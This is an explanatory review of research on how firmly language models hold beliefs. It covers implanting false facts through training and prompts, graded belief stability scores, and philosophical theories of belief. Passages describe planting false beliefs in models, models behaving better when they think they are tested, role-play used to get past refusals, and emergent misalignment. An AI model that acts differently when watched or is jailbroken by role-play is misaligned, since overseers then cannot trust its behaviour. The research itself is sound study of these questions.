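One proposed remedy is to test models in scenarios where a false answer would hurt someone. Developers train models to avoid causing harm, so a model that is only pretending to believe a falsehood should abandon it there. For instance, a model pretending that a poisonous mushroom is edible should stop if a user is about to cook it, while one that really believed it would raise no objection. In such tests, the pretending model answered in line with the falsehood much less often than document-trained models did, at least for subtle facts and events before the cutoff.

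This is better evidence than another round of direct questions, but it depends on the model's aversion to harm being stronger than its tendency to stay in role. It may not be, since users have long used role-play to get models to write harmful text they would otherwise refuse to write. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a cautious model might decline to recommend a wild mushroom even if it believed the mushroom was safe.

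Slocum and colleagues also changed the training itself. When they put a notice at the top of every document saying that its contents were false, the training still implanted the plausible facts and was less effective only for the egregious ones. But when they trained a model on conversations that included an instruction to pretend, and then removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the facts as true. They suggest that the model had learned the facts as part of the pretense, which left its ordinary answers unchanged.

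A simpler explanation is that the model learned to give false answers only when it saw the instruction. On either explanation, explicit pretending depended on a cue, while the answers learned from documents did not. This counts against the idea that document-trained models are pretending in the same way, though they could still be playing a role all the time. But the longer a model keeps up such a role, in other languages, in practical work and to its own disadvantage, the less difference there is between playing the role and believing. The remaining disagreement is about how the model would behave in some untested situation, or about what is happening inside it.

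### One model for thousands of facts

Training on documents requires a new run for every set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) therefore tried to produce a single model that would believe anything placed in a marked field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in that field before each document, and then gave it facts it had never seen.

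To address one obvious form of playing along, the researchers count an answer only if the model acts on the fact and never mentions, even in its written reasoning, that the fact came from the prompt. In one case, the field contained the claim that New York City was the capital of Canada and lay in the Himalayas. The researchers then asked how high above sea level Canada's capital was. A model that answers "according to the provided facts" and gives a mountain altitude fails, because it is following an instruction.

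On simple questions about new facts, the original model passed 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. After the first 100 facts, each tenfold increase added only about 10 points.

The results varied across the parts of belief depth. On consequences and numerical estimates, the model came close to models trained separately on each fact, except for events after the cutoff. It did worse on practical tasks, where it mentioned the prompt more often, and worse still when users pushed back. Events after the cutoff, which Slocum and colleagues had found easy to implant, were now among the hardest, because the model had no prior knowledge of them and so tended to attribute them to the prompt. How easily a fact can be implanted therefore depends on the method as well as the fact's plausibility.

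Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using facts without mentioning where they came from. Its scores rose on several tests, including pushback. The researchers acknowledge that these scores are harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to hide its source.

They therefore also looked at its internal activity, using a method called a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words it points toward. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while a model processed an answer based on a false fact. These words came up strongly in the original model, but hardly at all in a model trained on documents about that fact or in the model that had read the fact only in the marked field.

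This fits genuine belief, but the training may have taught the model just to stop checking the marked field, rather than to believe what it contains. The words came up more when the researchers put the same false statements elsewhere in the prompt. The lens can show that a model isn't internally objecting to a claim, which is not quite the same as showing that the model believes it.

The lens does help with a different worry, that training on false documents makes a model gullible in general. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. That general decline could have explained why the models accepted the implanted fact, but they still registered other false facts as false, so the effect on the implanted fact was at least partly specific to it.

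Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that their model believes facts about its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it. For those facts they measured only whether its behavior changed, which could happen because the model was convinced or because it was going along with what it had read. Safety researchers would most like to implant beliefs of this kind, since a model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than usual. In preliminary trials, putting such statements in the special field worked no better than using an ordinary prompt.

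## Graded belief stability: a 2026 measure tested on twelve models

Implanting a fact lets researchers follow one chosen belief at a time. But how firmly a model holds a belief may also depend on what else it accepts, as with the hypothetical model that places Oslo in Norway without ruling out Sweden. Dies and colleagues tried to measure this dependence in twelve language models using graded belief stability, a measure that comes from a philosophical debate about how all-or-nothing belief relates to probability.

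### The Lockean and Humean theses

People have varying degrees of confidence in things, but they also simply believe some of them. The most natural way to connect confidence with belief is the Lockean thesis, which holds that a person believes a proposition when they give it a probability above some threshold, such as 90%.

*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* describes two serious drawbacks of defining belief as confidence above a threshold, and a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner illustrates both. Each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so a person with a 90% threshold believes of every ticket that it will lose. They also know that one ticket will win, so their beliefs contradict one another. The second drawback is that they believe each of the first 20 tickets will lose but don't believe that all 20 will lose, because the probability of that is only 80%.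 If the threshold is raised to 99.9%, the same problems arise in a larger lottery.

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, in *The Humean Thesis on Belief*, proposes that belief corresponds to a probability that is stably high. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an exact version, on which a person believes A if and only if

P(A | E) > r

for every proposition E that has some probability of being true and that the person does not disbelieve. P(A | E) is the probability of A on the supposition that E is true. The threshold r is at least one half, and disbelieving E means believing that it is false.

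The Humean thesis rules out the lottery beliefs. Suppose someone believes that ticket 1 will lose but has not ruled out ticket 2. Then they don't disbelieve that the winner is one of those two tickets. On that supposition, ticket 1 has only an even chance of losing, which is not above any permitted threshold. So they don't really believe that ticket 1 will lose, even though they are 99% sure of it. (If they have ruled out ticket 2 as well, ticket 3 will do instead, and they can't rule out every ticket without contradicting themselves.)

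By contrast, someone who is only 90% sure that their keys are in the kitchen can still believe they are there. If only the keys' location is in question, any supposition that leaves the kitchen possible keeps the probability at 90% or raises it. Supposing that the keys are somewhere else would end the belief, but someone with that belief has already rejected that supposition.

This makes the thesis somewhat circular, because what a person must suppose depends on what they already believe. A more cautious person with the same probabilities could also satisfy the thesis while having no belief about where the keys are. According to *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025), choosing between such sets of beliefs amounts to choosing a Lockean threshold, so in one sense the Humean thesis refines the Lockean one. Leitgeb argues that the Humean thesis also has attractive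 consequences, including that people believe whatever follows logically from their beliefs.

*Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) rejects the idea that rational belief should be stable in anything like the way the Humean thesis requires. The requirement does look strict. Someone may believe that a friend is at home without having ruled out that the friend's car is gone, then reasonably give up the belief on finding the garage empty. On the Humean thesis, that person never believed it. Richard Pettigrew, replying to Leitgeb in *Pluralism about Belief States*, suggests that there may be several kinds of all-or-nothing state, each playing some of the roles that Leitgeb assigns to belief alone. Eaton and colleagues came to a similar view of attitude strength.

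*Belief Revision from Probability* also points out that, despite the word "stability", the thesis concerns a person's probabilities at a single moment. A belief could therefore pass the test one day and be lost the next. In the psychologists' terms, the thesis describes something closer to resistance than to persistence.

### From a statement to a score

Dies and colleagues took their statements and their main probe from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which one of them, Tina Eliassi-Rad, wrote with Germans Savcisens. The statements cover where cities are, which drugs treat which conditions, and what words mean. Some are true, some are false, and some are about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." A program generated the invented names by imitating the letter patterns of real ones. A model has no basis for calling such a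 statement true or false, so ideally it would suspend judgment.

For each statement, the probe gives three probabilities, for true, false and neither. The statement counts as one of the model's beliefs if "true" is highest, for example at 85%, with 5% for "false" and 10% for "neither". If "false" is highest, the model disbelieves the statement, and if "neither" is highest, it suspends judgment. A false statement can count as a belief because only the probe's probabilities matter. The researchers trained the probe on about 55% of the statements, used another 20% to turn its raw scores into probabilities, and measured beliefs on the rest. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had 629 beliefs about cities and suspended judgment on 584 statements.

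For each model and subject, the researchers set the threshold at the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that counted as beliefs. The three probabilities sum to 1, so the highest can be well below 0.5. The thresholds ranged from 0.357 to 0.557, and 20 of the 36 were clearly below 0.5, the lowest value that the Humean thesis permits. A single weakly supported belief also sets the threshold for all the others, and a lower threshold makes every belief look more stable.

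The researchers then estimated the probability of each belief P given each other statement x that the model did not disbelieve. They wrote every such pair as a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and applied a second probe to the model's activations. They had trained this probe on sentences of the same form, using a rule from a three-valued logic. Under this rule, the sentence has the same truth value as P if x is true or is neither true nor false, and the sentence is neither true nor false if x is false. They used the probability that the second probe assigned to "true" as P(P | x). There were about 29.7 million pairs across all models and subjects.

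The stability of P, written γ(P), is the share of these statements under which P stays above the threshold t:

γ(P) = (number of x for which P(P | x) > t) ÷ (number of x)

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the probability of P under five other statements is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.4. Four of the five probabilities are above the threshold, so the stability of P is 0.8. On a yes-or-no test, P would count as unstable because of the 0.4, just like a belief that fell below the threshold under all five statements.

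The score doesn't reflect how far above or below the threshold a probability lies. A second belief with a probability of 0.61 under every statement would have a stability of 1, although the first belief has a higher average probability (0.69). The score can also depend heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.68 would lower the first belief's score from 0.8 to 0.6.

### Stability and answer probability

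The table gives the main results. The first three rows show the median across the twelve models.

| Result | Cities | Medical uses | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in stability that answer probability explains | 46% | 39% | 47% |
| Mean stability of a model's beliefs | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Adjustment needed for coherent probabilities | 1.5 points | 5.2 points | 6.2 points |
| Models whose less stable beliefs moved more under challenge | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
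| Models for which the confidence interval was wholly positive | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Dies and colleagues first checked whether stability measured anything beyond answer probability. They fitted a flexible curve that predicted a belief's stability from the probability the probe gave it, then tested the curve on beliefs left out of the fit. In each subject, probability explained less than half of the variation in stability for the median model.

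Different models tended to agree on which beliefs were less stable than their probability suggested, which suggests that the remaining variation in stability was not all noise. Of the correlations between pairs of models, 99% were positive, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31 depending on the subject. These correlations are modest, and they may have arisen because all the models processed the same statements and the researchers used the same kind of probe for each. A statement with an awkward drug name, for example, might be hard to probe in any model. The researchers acknowledge that this analysis can't separate relations among a model's beliefs from features of the statements or of the measurement.

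Beliefs about cities had the highest median stability in 11 of the 12 models. The thresholds don't explain this, because the threshold for cities was higher than the one for words in every model, and higher than the one for medical uses in all but one. The thresholds may explain why Llama 3.2 3B was the exception. It had its highest median stability for words, where its threshold was 0.395, compared with 0.506 for cities.

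Neither a model's number of parameters nor its number of layers consistently predicted stability. Training models to follow instructions made more difference. The trained models had higher average stability than their base versions in 28 of 36 comparisons on beliefs that both versions held.

### What lowers a score

Most of the statements in these tests are unrelated. For example, supposing that Surat is in India should not change the probability that Oslo is in Norway. Almost all of an ideally rational reasoner's beliefs would therefore have a stability close to 1.

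A single rival claim would hardly affect the score either. Dies and colleagues tested each belief about a city against about 1,200 other statements. They introduce their measure with the example of Oslo, but if "Oslo is in Sweden" were the only statement that pushed "Oslo is in Norway" below the threshold, the score would fall by less than 0.001.

Actual scores were much lower. A mean of 0.71 for medical uses implies that, on average, more than a quarter of the other statements pushed a belief below the threshold. Nearly all of those statements must have been irrelevant to the belief. The second probe had learned to label "Given x, P" as true whenever P was true and x was either true or about something invented, whatever the subject of x. A perfect version of that probe would give nearly every true belief the top score. So a low score for a true belief means either that x disturbed the model's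 internal representation of P or that the probe made mistakes.

The researchers' test of coherence supports this reading. For each pair, they checked whether the probabilities for P, for x and for "Given x, P" could all come from a single consistent assignment of probabilities. No more than 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent for any model and subject. Exact coherence is a strict standard for quantities measured separately, so they also calculated the smallest adjustment that would make each set of probabilities coherent. The typical adjustment was between 1.5 and 6.2 percentage points for each probability.

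These adjustments are small but not negligible. Each is a root mean square (a kind of average) over nine probabilities, so an adjustment of 5.2 points could mean that two of the nine changed by 11 points and the others stayed the same. An 11-point change can easily take a belief across the threshold, and the researchers warn that stability scores might differ after the adjustment.

Coherence also limits how much support a belief can lose. In the logic the researchers use, supposing x can lower the probability of P by no more than the probability that x is false. If P has a probability of 95% and x has a 5% chance of being false, the probability of P given x must be at least 90%. Since x is always something the model does not disbelieve, its chance of being false is often small. Much of the measured instability is therefore probably incoherence rather than a sensible response to conflicts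 among the model's beliefs.

The score may still be useful as a measure of how easily a model's support for one claim weakens when another claim appears beside it. But that is closer to distractibility than to what Leitgeb means by stability.

### Invented and fictional statements

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, an earlier study by the same group first posted in November 2025, gives more direct evidence that irrelevant statements can disturb a model's answers. The researchers asked 21 models whether true statements were true, false or neither, then asked again with a list of 100 other statements placed before the question. Some lists contained invented statements like the one about Norminsk. Others contained fictional statements that had probably appeared in the models' training data, such as that Bikini Bottom, the cartoon character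 SpongeBob's home, is in the Pacific Ocean.

After reading invented statements about cities, the median model changed its answer on just over half of the statements it had previously called true. After reading fictional statements, it changed its answer on 27%, or on 17% when every statement in the list was correct within its own story. For word meanings, the figures were 49% to 67% after invented statements and about 30% after fictional ones. The difference was less clear for medical uses. Shorter lists of 20 or 50 statements gave similar results.

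Not all of these changes are lost beliefs. A model that answered "neither" counted as having withdrawn its answer, and a reader who has just seen 100 sentences about places that don't exist might reasonably suspect that the next question is about fiction too. The withdrawn statements were often ambiguous or obscure. One put Lima in the United States, which is true of the city in Ohio but not of the capital of Peru. Another said that a violin is "a string", which is true only if "string" means a stringed instrument. Rare words or concepts were a recurring theme in the withdrawals of 15 of the 21 models. This part of the study was exploratory, and another language model proposed the themes.

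The researchers also looked for the same effect inside the models. They retrained the probe with invented or fictional statements labeled as true, then counted how many true statements it no longer classified as true. The median rates were below 2% for cities and below 8% for words. In this version of the test, the models never read the lists, and only the probe's training labels changed. The low rates therefore mainly show that the probe could still recognize true statements, not that the models' internal beliefs held steady while their answers changed.

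If unfamiliar statements disturb models more, a stability score depends on how many of them the researchers include. In the newer study, the model suspended judgment on about half of the statements it didn't reject about cities, a third of those about medical uses and three-fifths of those about words. Most of the statements on which it suspended judgment were presumably invented. A different mix would probably change every score, but the mix can't fully explain the differences between subjects, since medical beliefs were the least stable on average despite having the smallest share of such statements.

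### Challenging beliefs of equal probability

The strongest evidence that the score measures something useful comes from conversations. Dies and colleagues sorted each model's beliefs into pairs with almost the same answer probability but different stability. The average difference within pairs was about half a percentage point or less in probability and 0.07 to 0.30 in stability. The model judged each statement true or false, then faced three challenges, such as "Hmm, I'm not sure that's right. Can you double-check?" These challenges gave no reason for doubt, unlike the counterarguments in most of the switching studies.

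The researchers recorded the probability of the model's first answer after each challenge, then averaged the size of the changes from one round to the next. If the probability went from 95% to 85%, then to 80%, then back up to 90%, the changes would be 10, 5 and 10 points, and the average would be 8.3 points. A rise counts as much as a fall, so the measure doesn't distinguish a model that is losing confidence from one that is gaining it. It also doesn't record whether the answer switched.

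The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. If each combination were an independent coin toss, 30 or more would go this way about once in 30,000 tries. The combinations aren't independent, since the same models and statements recur, but luck is still an unlikely explanation for the overall direction.

The differences were small and mostly uncertain. The median difference in movement was 1.1 percentage points for cities, 2.6 for medical uses and 2.2 for words. The 95% confidence interval was wholly positive in only 11 of the 36 combinations, wholly negative in one, and included zero in the other 24. Ten of the 11 clearly positive results came from Gemma and Mistral models and one from a Qwen model. The Llama models produced none, and Llama 3.2 3B produced the one clearly negative result, on cities. The evidence therefore supports the link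 well for some models but not for others.

This is nonetheless a better test than Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, which measured confidence and instability from the same prompts. Here the stability score came from sentences such as "Given x, P" and was tested against a conversation with a doubtful user. The score had some predictive power there even among beliefs with equal probability, which suggests that it captures something about firmness that a single probability misses.

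### How much depends on the method

Dies and colleagues repeated their analyses with a second way of estimating the probability of P given x. They applied a probe to sentences of the form "x and P" to estimate the probabilities of all nine combinations of true, false and neither for the two statements. They then calculated the conditional probability, leaving out the cases in which "Given x, P" would be neither true nor false. If "Given x, P" has a 50% chance of being true, a 5% chance of being false and a 45% chance of being neither, the first method gives 50%, while the second gives 50 out of 55, or 91%.

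The second method put most scores close to 1 and shrank the differences between subjects. The two methods still ranked beliefs similarly, with median correlations between 0.71 and 0.81. The link with movement under challenge was weaker but went in the same direction in 26 of 36 combinations. Writing "P and x" instead of "x and P" also changed the estimates, although the order makes no logical difference.

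The results also depended on the choice of probe. One alternative largely reproduced the main results. Another, which separates true statements from the rest by comparing average activations, gave less coherent probabilities and a less consistent link with behavior. The researchers conclude that the relative order of beliefs is more trustworthy than the scores. A statement such as "this model's medical beliefs have a stability of 0.71" therefore means little unless the reader also knows the probe, the method and the set of other statements used.

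A probe's reading may also not be the model's own degree of confidence, as the researchers caution. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* illustrates the problem with two imaginary systems that store and report the same probability. One uses it in a further task and the other ignores it, so the stored number isn't enough to predict what either system will do. The challenge experiment partly addresses this worry by linking the scores to behavior, but its effects are small and uneven.

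The tests also covered a narrow range of beliefs and models. Every statement followed one of a few templates about cities, drugs or words, and the researchers tested each belief only against statements on the same subject. Claims in ordinary conversation often combine several propositions or depend on context, and it is not obvious how to divide them for a test like this. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and came out between February 2024 and March 2025, so all are far behind the best models of late 2026.

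A false belief can have a stability of 1, so even a perfect measure of stability would not measure reliability. The researchers therefore treat stability as a description of a model's beliefs and advise against using it as a target for improvement.

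## What the cases share, and whether a graded measure could replace yes-or-no belief

The stability score is one of the newest ways to measure how firmly a person or a model holds a view. In most of these methods, researchers record an answer, change something, and see how much of the answer stays the same.

| Case | What changed | What researchers measured | What predicted a firm answer | Did they check later behavior? |
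|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazio and Williams, 1984 election | Months of campaigning went by | How well summer attitudes predicted votes | Quick answers | Yes, votes as people reported them |
| Koriat and Adiv, repeated opinions | Only the order of the questions | Share of answers that students repeated | Confidence and, less clearly, speed | No |
| Krosnick and Schuman, question wording | Wording, order and answer options | Shift in a group's answers | Nothing consistent, except when a middle option appeared | No |
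| Marshall, poll counterarguments | An objection to the answer | Share of people who switched | Strong opinions, but only weakly | No |
| Zhuo and colleagues, rephrased prompts | Wording of the prompt | How often a model was right on one prompt and wrong on another | Answer probability, in three small models | No |
| *Who Flips?*, arguments for wrong answers | An argument for a wrong answer | Share of right answers that models abandoned | Mainly which model it was, but also short first answers with little hedging | No |
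| Slocum and colleagues, implanted facts | Warnings, debates and search results | How far a false fact behaved like a known truth | How plausible the unaltered model found the fact | In practical tasks, but not over time |
| Dies and colleagues, stability score | Other statements, then a doubtful user | Movement in the probability of an answer | The stability score, slightly | Only within one conversation |

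No single property predicts firmness in every row. In Koriat and Adiv's laboratory, people tended to repeat the answers they were more confident in, but certainty did almost nothing to keep survey answers from changing when the question was reworded. When we say that someone holds a view firmly, we therefore also need to say what the view has withstood. The last column also contains little evidence, since only the election study followed people to a real decision months later.

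### Where people and models differ

Fazio and Williams could telephone the same shoppers in November and ask how they had voted, but research on models has no equivalent follow-up. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a standard model's beliefs, if it has any, can change during training or within a single conversation, but not between conversations once training is over. Asking the model again after five months therefore repeats the first test, unless the developer has replaced it with a different model under the same name.

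It is also unclear whether a belief would belong to the trained model or to the particular run of it that is answering. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how much the run affects the answer. They had two models reason about uncertain cases, such as whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. For each case they collected five separate passages of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which passage preceded the answer.

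Two runs of one model can therefore disagree consistently, much as one of Koriat and Adiv's students might answer differently after sampling a different set of considerations. Still, answers given after one passage usually helped predict decisions made after another, so the runs had a good deal in common. Anyone measuring firmness has to specify whether the measure describes a model across many runs or one run in progress.

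Models do have an advantage for research, because a researcher can test each wording, objection and piece of evidence on a separate, identical copy that hasn't been given any of the others.

The causes of firmness also differ. A voter may stay loyal because of family, party or thirty years of habit, while a developer can make some models much harder to persuade by adding one sentence to the prompt.

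### A number in place of belief

The basic argument for replacing the yes-or-no question with a score is that a score contains more information. If we know that a model gives a claim a probability of 93%, we can work out whether the claim passes a threshold of 90% or 95%, but we can't recover the probability from knowing only that the model "believes" the claim. Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence that a single number can be enough.

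Nine models received up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, playing Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Some of the decisions came with stated penalties for mistakes, and others were bets.

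From some of the answers to a case, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. They then used it to predict the other answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula was

log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Each decision has its own α and β, and β must be positive so that a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. Together, α and β determine the value of *z* at which yes and no are equally likely.

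Suppose that value is 20% for the decision to test a patient. If β is 2, the model orders the test 75% of the time when its degree of belief is 30%, and 16% of the time when it is 10%. If β is 8, the figures are 99% and 0.2%. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models' decisions varied only loosely with *z*, while stronger models came closer to switching sharply at a threshold.

For the most capable models, the predictions generally ranked cases correctly 80–95% of the time and explained 60–90% of the variation in answers. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. In the best models, the model's own stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive performance. Self-report did much better here than in the persuasion experiments.

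But Smolin and Wilder tested only whether one number can represent how probable a model finds something, and for capable models in these settings it largely can. They didn't argue with the models between questions, so their results don't show whether one number can also represent how firmly a model holds a claim. Dies and colleagues found that beliefs with almost the same probability tended to move by different amounts when a user expressed doubt.

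### Keeping a threshold

Dies and colleagues take a more conservative approach, keeping belief as a yes-or-no category and reporting a stability score beside it.

The yes-or-no category of belief captures whether someone treats a matter as settled, which a probability doesn't. Two people may both think it 90% likely that a shop is open. One believes it's open, takes that for granted and walks there, while the other keeps the remaining 10% in mind and phones first. The category also makes clear what a measure of strength is measuring, since it would be odd to ask how firmly a model believes something it rejects.

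The disadvantage is that any threshold is partly arbitrary. With a cutoff of 90%, claims at 89% and 91% fall on opposite sides, although the model will probably treat them almost identically. Reporting strength as well reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the stability score itself depends on the threshold.

### A profile of dispositions

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, think and feel in certain ways, whatever brain mechanism produces those tendencies. Similarly, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous would say so if asked, refuse to wear them, recoil at the sight of them and think less of a friend who bought a pair. The belief is the whole pattern, and no single part of it is essential.

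On this account the pattern includes conscious experiences, and nobody knows whether AI systems have any. Schwitzgebel therefore suggests a substitute, "belief*", that leaves consciousness out. A language model has a belief* in a claim if it meets five conditions, all of them deliberately imprecise:

- It consistently states the claim when someone asks about it directly.
- It often states the claim when the claim is relevant to something else it is writing.
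- It rarely denies the claim or its obvious consequences, or professes ignorance of them.
- It draws the claim's straightforward implications when they matter to its answer.
- These tendencies are fairly stable unless new evidence against the claim appears.

The last condition resembles the durability of a strong attitude, except that it allows for change in response to evidence. Schwitzgebel judged that the models of early 2025 met the conditions when the subject was common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that the element two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table was iron, then listed the elements and concluded that it was cobalt. That model is now far out of date, but the same question arises for any model on subjects where its answers become inconsistent.

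A person or model can meet some conditions for belief and not others. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but act as if they assumed otherwise. Schwitzgebel calls these "in-between" cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it. His *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017) argues that fully believing a proposition requires living accordingly as well as agreeing with it.

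No single probability predicts both what these people say and what they do. They speak without hesitation and then act differently, whereas someone who was 50% sure would hesitate in both speech and action. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false law of gravity was a similar case. It used the law in its physics but rejected it in a critique.

A profile's weakness is that its list of dispositions is open-ended. Two researchers could test different dispositions and reach different conclusions, and nothing in the theory determines how much each disposition counts. Schwitzgebel accepts this and recommends attributing a belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose. This is less satisfying than a formula, but it fits the evidence on attitude strength better than the alternatives, because different indicators of strength predict different outcomes.

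### An internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model by asking whether it internally marks sentences as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and uses those marks to generate text. They propose four requirements for belief, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. It is not enough by itself, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test sentences. One published probe for truth had picked up such a property. When Herrmann and Levinstein reexamined it, its accuracy was over 80% on a set of common facts, but fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

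*Coherence* requires the representation to be consistent with logic and probability, and to give the same reading for sentences that mean the same thing. *Uniformity* requires it to work the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on medicine. Uniformity matters mostly for practical reasons, since a researcher could hardly use a representation that took a different form for every topic.

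*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces an answer. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers alter its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" to mark the sentence as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper, the change is evidence of use. A probe that only reads information from the model can't establish that the model uses it.

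An internal representation could explain a model's behavior and might reveal a belief that the model conceals. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. But Schwitzgebel objects to requiring any particular internal structure for belief. An alien who recoiled from plaid dungarees just as a person does would surely find them hideous, even if its brain worked completely differently.

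Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that behavior alone was unlikely to reveal a model's beliefs, partly because a model can't collect winnings from a bet. Economists often use bets to find out what people really expect. Smolin and Wilder offered models hypothetical bets anyway. A bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking only when the event's probability is above one third. Their strongest models took such bets at close to the right probabilities, while weaker models often needed a higher probability when a choice was framed as a bet. Researchers may therefore be able to learn more from the behavior of capable models than they could in 2024.

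None of the four requirements concerns how long a belief lasts. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss stability over time but leave open whether to require it, partly because philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires it. A representation could meet all four requirements and still change as soon as a user objected, so a measure of strength would add to their list.

### Role-play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that it makes little sense to attribute literal beliefs to a chatbot. The underlying model continues text in the way its training data makes likely. Given a script about a helpful assistant, it produces what such an assistant would probably say. They call this "role-play all the way down", meaning that the character may appear to have beliefs, but nothing behind it holds them.

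Their best illustration is a game of 20 questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers questions about it, and finally names an object that fits all its answers. If the user has it generate the last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. A person who had really chosen an object would name the same one each time. The chatbot was only keeping its answers consistent. (It could commit to an object by recording one in hidden notes, as the paper acknowledges.)

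The paper treats factual mistakes in a similar way. A chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the World Cup in 2022 may say that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues describe this as playing the part of a knowledgeable person in 2018, although it looks like a person's honest mistake.

This view easily explains why a model will defend the theory of evolution in one conversation and deny it in the next, but it is less convincing about what makes the performance possible. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that an improvising actor's character sounds angry because a real actor intends it to. If a model has no mental states, something else has to explain why people can predict its behavior by treating it as a character with beliefs.

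Imitation of human text reasonably explains the behavior of a raw model, which drifts from one voice to another. Shanahan and colleagues concentrated on models of that kind. Imitation works less well as an explanation for modern assistants, which pursue consistent goals, take in new information and cooperate with other systems. Shevlin suggests attributing belief to them in a limited way, by degrees and along several dimensions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a similarly modest case for attributing undemanding states such as knowledge and belief, but urges more caution about consciousness.

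Researchers who accept the role-play view can still use graded measurements, but they would take a high resistance score as evidence of how persistently a model stays in a role, not of what it believes.

### Firmness and stubbornness

A model could score highly on firmness because it fails to learn from evidence. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues that anyone who believes something must be able to revise it in response to relevant evidence against it. Without that ability, their state is something else, such as a supposition or a pretense. On this view, a model with a perfect resistance score might have no beliefs.

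Some philosophers disagree and count clinical delusions as beliefs, even though patients hold on to them against overwhelming evidence. But a graded measure doesn't have to settle that dispute. Helton requires the ability to revise, and someone with that ability can still resist bad arguments. Researchers can therefore separately measure how often a model changes its position in response to empty or misleading objections and how often it does so in response to sound ones.

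Very few of the experiments on models report both figures. Dies and colleagues suggest going further by varying how relevant, reliable and strong the new information is. A reasonable believer should revise a belief more in response to a laboratory report than to a stranger's hunch.

The same test would help with people, since Marshall's polls couldn't show whether an objection's merits had persuaded those who switched or whether they would have given in to any objection.

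### A firm fifty-fifty

Suppose someone considers every possible bias equally likely for each of two coins. They toss the first 2,000 times and get 1,000 heads, but never toss the second. For them, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins. If each coin then comes up heads four times in a row, the probability of another head rises to 83% for the second coin but only to 50.1% for the first.

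The example, though not its numbers, comes from *Credal resilience*, an entry on the EA Forum, an online forum about doing good effectively. Resilience is how little a probability changes when new evidence arrives. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a concept of this kind in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity* (1977).

Someone who steadily assigns a 50% probability to the coin landing heads does not believe that it will land heads. Similarly, a sensible model should give a probability of about 50% to the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars, and keep it there however often a user insists or rewords the question. A score that measured only resistance to change would rank this claim among the model's firmest beliefs, even though the model doesn't believe it.

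The objection defeats any proposal to replace belief with strength alone, but not a graded account that reports probability and resilience separately. Reporting both also distinguishes a model that has good reason to suspend judgment from one that is guessing. Both models may give a claim a probability of 50%, but the first should stay there under pressure, while the second may move to 80% in one wording and 20% in another. Smith and Converse would recognize the second case as something like a nonattitude.

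### Habits of speech

A press officer can repeat a company's position through an hour of hostile questions while privately doubting it. If developers can train a model to keep its position when challenged, its resistance may likewise be a habit that doesn't reflect belief.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide evidence that this can happen. They trained models to play historical figures and tested them on claims the figures would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible "ether". One method trained a model on 300 in-character answers. A more elaborate method, called character training, taught the model a written description of the figure's voice and worldview, then had it practice describing itself in that role. For comparison, they included a case of emergent misalignment,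 in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

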